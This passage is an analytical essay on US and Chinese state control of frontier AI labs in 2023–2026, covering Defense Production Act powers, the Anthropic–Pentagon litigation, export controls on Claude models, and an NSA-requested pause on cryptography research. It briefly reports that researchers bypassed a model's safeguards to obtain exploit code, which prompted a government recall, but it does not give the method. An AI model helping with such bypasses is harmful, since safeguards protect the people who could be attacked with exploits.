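The labs have also begun offering the state some of these decisions. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that included a power to block training or release. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans, and for labs to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Sacks is right to ask who benefits from rules that the largest companies propose. Still, officials would meet less resistance than the argument usually assumes. Whether they want permanent power over releases probably depends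 on who is in office, but almost any administration would want to decide what happens to a model it feared.

### Whether a government can take over a lab

Forethought thinks a private company is unlikely to become a world government because the company's own government is much stronger. The state can monitor the company and, once it is clearly becoming very powerful, take control by force or threaten to. Forethought therefore expects a private AGI project to become a government project anyway, set up hastily and without other countries. The threat can work even if the takeover is illegal. The blogger Sergey argues in *Questioning Power* that a lab the government paralysed for three years would have dropped out of the race by the time it won in court.

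AI labs are also politically exposed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) compares them with defence contractors, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in important political districts. An AGI company would be a tempting target because it might make enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs. But if more politicians and wealthy investors own its shares, more people with influence will defend its property rights.

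A government that seizes a lab gets the weights and the servers, but it can't make the researchers stay. It can block a release without anyone's help and run a finished model with a modest staff, but it can't build the next one without people who know how. Aschenbrenner expected AI to do most of the labs' own work by the time superintelligence arrived. If so, departing researchers would have less bargaining power by then, though a government that took over earlier would still need them.

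The labs might also gain leverage over the state. Sharma and Monalisa argue in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that governments increasingly exercise their authority through systems that private companies built. An intelligence agency that relies on a model will hesitate to wreck the company that maintains it. For now, competition limits this leverage because the government can switch suppliers. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. If only one lab could supply what the military needed, or if all the labs refused together, officials would have more reason to take control, but they would also risk more by trying.

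### Lighter measures and open weights

Aschenbrenner thought regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, but not if it began to improve itself. Officials would then face a new emergency every week. They might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests were ambiguous, or press on because China had just stolen the weights. His other reason was Chinese espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says it is almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party has already penetrated every American frontier lab.

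Bostrom agrees that ordinary rule-making would be too slow, but he doesn't think the government has to own the company. Senior officials could meet its managers regularly, work inside it or sit on a board that monitors it continuously. The labs can also improve their own security. InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the weights better. The delay shows that a company will give up time for security, and that Anthropic did not think its protection was good enough.

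Some of these "lighter" measures would still give the state considerable control. Amodei's plan calls for risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators with employee-level access, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may be used to help build its successor, and safety thresholds that a lab must meet before going further. The government could block a model that failed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei presents this as a middle way, while Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, thinks it far too weak. Yet even this plan would let the state grant or refuse permission. Such measures therefore count strongly against predictions of state ownership but hardly at all against the argument's more modest conclusion.

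Requiring only transparency would be a truly light option. Amodei at first argued for starting there, hoping that the evidence would lead to better rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls this dangerously naive given his own forecast that powerful AI was only one or two years away. By June 2026 Amodei was writing that measures such as transparency laws were not enough, and by November he had moved most of the way towards his critics' position.

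Open weights are a harder problem for the argument, because a government may see no point in imposing controls that don't work. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want governments to work on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, as well as on keeping models out of the wrong hands. Governments sometimes accept imperfect controls to gain a few months, and Aschenbrenner thought a few months could be decisive. Governments might also control chips instead of models, which would hurt anyone who had bought hardware to escape state control.

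### Four triggers for harder control

The Cairo Review's four triggers for harder control put pressure on different parts of the argument.

| Trigger | Premise it bears on | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a recognised threshold in hacking, biology, automated research or strategic planning | AI affects a state's survival | Officials no longer have to take the danger on trust, especially if the lab itself says general release is unsafe |
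| The government learns too late about a training run or a jump in capability, or cannot evaluate it independently | Governments will notice in time | Officials discover that voluntary reporting has failed |
| The military comes to depend on the models for cyber operations, targeting or logistics | Governments will want the decisions | Commanders demand guaranteed access and the right to override a lab's restrictions |
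| China makes a breakthrough, a large loophole in offshore compute comes to light, or a rival threatens America's lead by giving frontier models to its military | Costs and weaker measures won't stop governments | Officials accept costs that they would otherwise have refused |

By mid-2026 the first of these had partly happened. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release because of its hacking ability, and The Cairo Review counts that as an early version of the trigger. Military and intelligence dependence was also growing, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

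A loss of visibility would show that the government had failed to notice in time to control that particular model, but it would also make control of the next one much more likely. A shock from abroad might frighten officials into taking charge of the labs, or into removing every rule that slows the labs down, as Trump's comments about China suggest.

### Predicting control and wanting it

Whether state control is likely is a separate question from whether it would be good, and people who argue about the second question often rely on quite different premises from Aschenbrenner's.

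In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue for public ownership of the two companies if they fail as businesses. The research side would become something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and the data centres would be run like a water or electricity utility. The models would serve the public without advertising. Schneier and Sanders call the pursuit of AGI fanciful, so their case for public ownership doesn't depend on AI threatening anybody's survival. They would put researchers on civil-service pay and let the dissatisfied leave. This is a real weakness, because by their own account frontier models lose their value within months, and an agency that lost its best people could soon own little of value.

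The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and its ownership a "sovereignty question". Unlike Aschenbrenner, he worries less about China than about a few rich men whose account of their own technology he doesn't trust. He suspects the labs' warnings of extinction may be partly meant to raise their share prices. If so, the case for treating the models as weapons is weaker, though his objection to the owners remains.

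Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute opposes public ownership of AI, as well as smaller equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships". He argues that officials would choose winners, that companies would compete for political favour, and that a government with shares in a model would try to influence what the model may say. As evidence, he notes that the Trump administration used its special rights in US Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. He also describes the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter had put in charge of the board, decided that the airlines had captured it beyond repair and helped to abolish it. These are good reasons for a government to stay out of AI but poor evidence that it will, since officials took control in each of his examples despite the drawbacks.

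Bostrom would leave AGI in private companies. People and governments anywhere could buy shares, while the host government would set safety rules and could block a product or halt development. He argues that this would spread ownership more evenly than an American state project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of humanity, shared a project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and the coefficient doesn't measure how well either group would use its power.

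His plan also depends on the host government promising not to seize the company, a promise that a later government could break. He suggests putting some data centres abroad, or giving several foreign countries keys that could together switch off the American ones. Washington would be very unlikely to accept that. His precautions suggest that he takes the prediction of state control seriously, even though he would like to prevent it.

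Forethought, by contrast, would rather have a coalition of democracies than a company in charge of the first AGI project if that project might turn into a world government. The arrangement would be temporary, and the democracies would have to renegotiate it. Forethought presents this preference as one consideration among many.

### Whether advocacy changes the odds

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay, rejects Aschenbrenner's claim that he is only describing what will happen. It argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous race he describes more likely. The timing gives this some support. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, but the idea reached a wide audience only with his essays. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises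 Congress, has since formally recommended such a project. The essays may not have caused the recommendation, since rapid progress in AI could have produced both.

The labs' campaign in the autumn of 2026 is a better test, because some of the most powerful companies in the world were asking for binding limits. They had a voluntary accord at the White House seventeen days after Amodei's September essay, but still no law by the end of November. Advocacy seems to have helped with the step that required the least of the government, though the White House may have wanted an accord anyway. The toughest American action of the summer, the order against Anthropic's models, followed a report of a way to bypass one model's safeguards.

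Advocates probably have more influence over what a government does in a crisis than over whether the crisis comes. Frightened officials tend to use whatever plan is ready. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning. A proposal like Bostrom's has no comparable place in American legislation, so officials in a hurry would be less likely to use it.

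## What the US government did in 2026 and the legal powers it used

Congress has passed no law that lets officials approve or stop a frontier model. Officials who wanted to influence the labs therefore used laws on wartime supply, exports and government purchasing, or asked them to cooperate voluntarily. What officials could decide depended on which law they used and whether the lab was willing to resist.

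### The 2023 reporting rule

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, grants several powers. One lets the president make companies fill defence orders before other orders. Another lets the government require companies to report what they can supply for national defence. President Biden used that power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023.

His order covered anyone who trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences). The developer had to tell the government how it protected the weights, who owned them, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and computing power. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second,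 so a cluster that size would need roughly 100,000 of them. At full speed, it would reach the 10^26 threshold in just under 12 days.

The rule gave the government only information, so a developer that reported an alarming test result could still release the model. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Trump could end the reporting duty without Congress because Biden had created it by executive order.

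### The Pentagon's demand

Thirteen months later the Pentagon threatened to use the same act's much stronger power to compel supply. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every remaining restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

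On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

It isn't clear that the act would have worked. It can require a company to fill the Pentagon's orders before other customers' orders for something it already sells. But the regulations that implement this power let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that a Claude retrained without limits was a product it had never offered. The government would have replied that the needs of national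 defence override a usage policy. No court had to decide who was right, because Hegseth chose the label instead.

As Judge Lin later pointed out, the two threats also contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

### Two designations and two rulings

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even unrelated ones. The Pentagon issued the formal paperwork on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the paperwork in two courts.

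| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
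| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had almost no evidence of a risk. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and can't see what soldiers ask it. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped that argument and instead cited the risk that Anthropic might sabotage a future update. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

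The judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by not giving it a hearing first. She also held that § 3252 did not authorise a ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* had stopped agencies from enforcing the measures. She made that relief permanent but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from other suppliers.

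The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the other designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second challenge to protect its position, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

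In September the DC Circuit majority held that a company "manipulates" its model by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. It also held that giving Anthropic a chance to object afterwards satisfied due process, since the government had a legitimate need to act quickly.

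Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list about sabotage and malice, so it should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. On the majority's reading, a contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction must drop it or risk the label. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review thought the ruling could apply to any software supplier that can push an update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

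The rulings disagree about why the Pentagon acted, but they agree more on what it may do. It can refuse to buy from Anthropic, and under the second law it can keep Claude out of its contractors' federal work. The total boycott that Hegseth announced has no surviving legal basis. The Pentagon has so far failed to gain operational direction over the lab, because Anthropic kept both restrictions. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's claim that the blacklisting has lost it billions of dollars in business, but investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. A smaller lab might not have held out, and Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract must allow any lawful use.

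On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the company, arguing that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion first and supplied reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In California, there had been no further action by about mid-October, according to a later National Law Review article.

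Congress could settle the matter more simply. By July, a defence bill included language that would bar the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Early access under the June order

While the administration's lawyers called Anthropic a risk, the administration was eager to use Mythos, a model the company had announced in April. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, soon began to deploy it. The White House then wanted to see models with this much hacking ability before other people did. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June.

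The order told agencies to build classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The arrangement had to be voluntary because a president can use an order like this to direct his own agencies, but not to bind a private company.

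Section 3(c) also provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. This limit covers only that section of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. An official could still stop a release under a different law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still secret. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a lab could share a model with a foreign government. Keeping the hacking tests secret is easy to defend, because attackers could learn from a published test what officials fear, but the reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear.

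### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of security partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national. It had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both versions down for all its customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers only to "national security authorities" and says the letter gave no details of the concern.

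An export control requires a licence before goods, technology or access reach foreigners. Under American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, called a "deemed export", so an export order could lock a foreign engineer in San Francisco out of a model she had helped build. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

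The Commerce Department's main authority over exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it act quickly and with little outside supervision. The act exempts most of the department's export decisions from the statute under which courts normally review agency decisions. Judge Lin relied partly on that statute when she ruled against the Pentagon. A company can still bring constitutional claims. It could also argue that answering a foreigner's prompt exports nothing, since the weights never leave the lab's servers. The department's earlier guidance had generally treated remote use of software as a service outside the export rules. Anthropic complied with the June order and negotiated, which left the question open.

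A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept nothing from America's adversaries that they didn't already have. Anthropic is an interested party, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. On 12 June, however, the model was only three days old, and officials didn't yet know whether the method would work on more dangerous requests.

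Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute, with clear rules and technical evidence. It also warned that if a narrow bypass of safeguards justified a recall, no lab could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has such gaps.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, a large amount of compute, and advance copies of Anthropic's reports on misuse. Anthropic called these commitments and said some of them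 continued older work, but they look much like conditions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

For 18 days, then, the government had control at the level of permission over one company's best model. The order formally covered only foreigners, and Americans lost access because of a practical difficulty. A lab that learns to verify nationality could obey the next order without cutting off a single American, which would make such an order cheaper to issue and leave foreign customers more exposed. (Governments abroad noticed.)

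### Is it licensing?

OpenAI had a similar experience without receiving an order. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it not to release the model more widely. Sam Altman told users this was "bad news." On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

In mid-July, CNBC reported that officials were also deciding who could have early access. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work with Mythos, and OpenAI had run a similar scheme called Daybreak. Two unnamed people told CNBC that both lists now needed government approval. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with the White House's position that participation is voluntary.

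*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps are in effect a licensing system. Conner also wrote the October article on the secret framework, and he works for a liberal think tank that distrusts this president. He fears that officials could give one political party early access to a model and refuse the other, or hold back the competitor of a company they favour, though he has no example of either. But he accepts that the June order against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to create an explicitly temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to the courts.

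One lab, Anthropic, does seem to have refused a request. Bove, citing Politico, reports that the administration asked it to take Fable off the market voluntarily and that Amodei resisted. If the request came before the order of 12 June, as seems likely, the refusal led the government to use compulsion within days of the model's release. When OpenAI received a request two weeks later, it knew what could happen if it refused. On this evidence, Conner is right about American releases of the most capable models in June and July. But "licensing" suggests more order than there was, because a licensing system has published criteria, a deadline and some route of appeal.

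Reports from December are consistent with this. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and he compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He names no models or sources for this. He approves of the arrangement, so he isn't writing as a hostile critic.

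### The accord and the cryptography pause

In public, the White House was moving towards lighter regulation of AI. Its September accord with six companies, which Trump described as self-policing, was one page long. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the text says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic.

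On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on dates. By the end of December each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will monitor its models for unexpected intrusions into computer systems. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards in place, and a committee of its board should have met to review compliance. The White House says the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by then (CNA, 2026). The dates make the accord easier to check, but they don't give officials any decisions to make.

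The government also tried to influence unreleased research. Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that their models were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared China might steal it.

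VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the labs complied, but Reuters' sources said that Google brought its cryptography research to a near standstill in November and that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026), which summarises the Reuters report, says the NSA is considering security clearances for researchers, a first look at any significant finding, and limits on commercial models' ability to find weaknesses in codes. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

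In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". They are probably right over a period of years, but the NSA may only want a delay of months, so that banks and governments can change their encryption first.

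This request reaches further into a lab than the June order did, because it concerns what researchers may investigate, long before there is a product to release. The government would also have a weaker legal basis for enforcing it if a lab refused. Government purchasing rules don't cover it, and export rules cover it only when the work reaches a foreigner. A flat ban on publishing a result would raise First Amendment problems, because American courts are very reluctant to let the government forbid publication in advance. Officials could try to show an immediate danger to national security, which is easier with a working attack on bank encryption than with a theorem. Courts won't consider these questions as long as the labs agree to wait.

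### Buying or seizing a lab

So far, the government has gained less control over companies through its investments than through its requests. It paid for its tenth of Intel with grants the company was already due, $5.7 billion under the CHIPS Act of 2022 and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Intel gave up the shares willingly, and OpenAI has discussed doing the same with 5% of its own. A company that does this has no constitutional complaint.

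If the government took a lab for public use against its owners' will, the Fifth Amendment's takings clause would require it to pay just compensation, which courts usually measure by market value. At Anthropic's May valuation, half the company would cost about $480 billion. The $42.6 billion valuation of a 5% stake in OpenAI implies about $850 billion for the whole company, so half would cost about $425 billion. A bare majority of both labs would cost around $900 billion, a hundred times what the government put into Intel. Only Congress can appropriate that much, so the takings clause allows nationalization but makes it very hard to do quickly and quietly.

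The Takings Clause offers weaker protection against lesser controls. If a rule only reduces a property's value, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, and owners usually lose. A lab would have a weak claim over an 18-day suspension. It would have a stronger one if the government copied its weights, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. But Monsanto lost its claim over data it had submitted knowing how the government might use them. A lab that joins a voluntary testing scheme may weaken its claim in the same way.

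A president also needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize property, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* after President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when Congress has opposed it. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A president who wanted to take ownership of a lab would therefore need to use another statute or ask Congress for a new one.

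Anthropic invoked *Youngstown* to challenge Trump's instruction that every agency stop using Claude. This was the only claim it lost outright in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court held that Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional powers, and that breaking a purchasing statute would not by itself have violated the Constitution. *Youngstown* protects a company much better against being commandeered by the government than against being boycotted by it.

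### Advances and reversals

Between October 2023 and early December 2026, there were eight increases in government control, four reversals, and two much-publicised measures that did not change who makes the decisions. This count is rough, because two of the reversals are rulings in the same case and the evidence for several of the increases comes from anonymous sources. Still, none of the four reversals has been undone so far, which is evidence against the ratchet version of inevitability, in which no loosening of control lasts.

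Each of them cancelled a formal order rather than a request. A court or a later official can cancel a signed order, but a lab that agrees to a request to wait has nothing to appeal, and the public may never learn that it waited. Counting only orders would therefore understate how fast government control has grown.

| Date | Event | Level of control | Direction | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
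| October 2023 | Biden requires reports on large training runs | Visibility | Advance | Ended January 2025 |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | Visibility | Reversal | Still revoked |
| August 2025 | Government agrees to take about a tenth of Intel | None | Neither | No board seat or information rights |
| February–March 2026 | Federal ban on Anthropic and two supply-chain designations | Operational direction (attempted) | Advance | Anthropic kept its two restrictions; one designation survives |
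| March 2026 | California court suspends the ban and one designation | Operational direction | Reversal | Made permanent in August |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 sets up early access | Visibility | Advance | In force; framework still secret in mid-October |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Permission | Advance | Lifted after 18 days |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Permission | Advance | Cleared for broad launch by 8 July |
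| 30 June 2026 | Government lifts the export controls | Permission | Reversal | Anthropic promised earlier access and more cooperation |
| July 2026 | Officials reportedly approve lists of early users | Permission | Advance | White House calls participation voluntary |
| 27 August 2026 | California court strikes down one designation | Operational direction | Reversal | No further action by about mid-October |
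| 25 September 2026 | D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation | Operational direction | Advance | Request for rehearing pending on 18 November |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | None | Neither | First deadlines on 31 December |
| October–November 2026 | Labs reportedly pause cryptography research at the NSA's request | Permission, over research | Advance | NSA considering stricter rules |

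## State control of AI in China, Europe and India

The American record alone can't show whether more capable models or American politics caused the new controls. If more capable models lead to government control, governments with very different institutions should end up with similar powers once they face similarly capable models. China, the European Union and India differ enough from the United States, and from one another, for a rough test of this.

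### How China steers its labs

China's leading labs are private companies, but they need the state's cooperation at several points, including the public launch of a model. The rules of July 2023, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must apply for a security assessment if their services are ones "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to the Library of Congress (2023), a phrase broad enough to cover any popular chatbot. An earlier draft would have required this of every provider. Providers of these services must also file their algorithms with the internet regulator. Under a companion standard, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*,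 they assess the safety of their own service and submit the report when they file.

These rules require companies to get permission from officials, but they mainly control what chatbots tell Chinese citizens. They don't cover research or tools that a company uses only internally. A lab could train a model that breaks into networks and use it internally without filing anything under the 2023 rules.

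Officials have other ways to influence a lab before it launches anything. The Cairo Review calls these "state steering", which includes cybersecurity reviews, data rules, Communist Party channels, government purchasing and partnerships with state-owned companies. Beijing has pushed its big state companies to invest in compute. Its latest five-year plan also provides for the government to buy and lease computing services, and for national monitoring and dispatch. When chips are scarce, whoever allocates computing capacity partly decides whose model gets trained. The state sometimes takes shares in companies too. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to name one of its three directors.

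Much of this influence is informal. A company that needs licences, state customers and state compute has good reason to follow an official's suggestion. Still, the influence may not reach as far as many Americans assume. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. (That is weak evidence, since China's military reveals little about its suppliers.)

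### Tighter rules in 2026

Beijing began by restricting foreign travel by the people who build the models. In May, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules on exit bans, which took effect on 15 September, cover possible breaches of industrial and technological security.

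Chinese officials became more worried about losing technology after Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, for $2 billion. Manus had moved from China to Singapore, but Beijing still made Meta undo the purchase. It then took steps to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms.

In July, China's commerce ministry met several labs to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. That month President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about AI's dangers, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In its draft of 16 October, the ministry tries to encourage openness while limiting the dangers. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list, banning exports of six and requiring licences for the other 17, according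 to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The bans cover tools for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure.

A lab would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that met any one of these tests:

- training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, a count that consists mainly of its weights;
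- the model ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

No released Chinese model had met the first test by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that test's threshold. Four models had met the second test. The third test is vague because the draft does not say who would rank the models, and it counts measures as varied as safety, training efficiency and number of requests. Officials could therefore probably apply it to almost any leading model.

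Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API, which lets their own software send requests to it, but installing the model on servers abroad would require a licence. The draft exempts technology that is already public. In answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry promised automatic licences for new open-source releases, almost as soon as a company applies. So the draft wouldn't end open-weight releases, but labs would have to apply first, and officials could later stop approving applications automatically.

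Only part of this is in force. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, which lets Beijing track these transfers. The bans and licences were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

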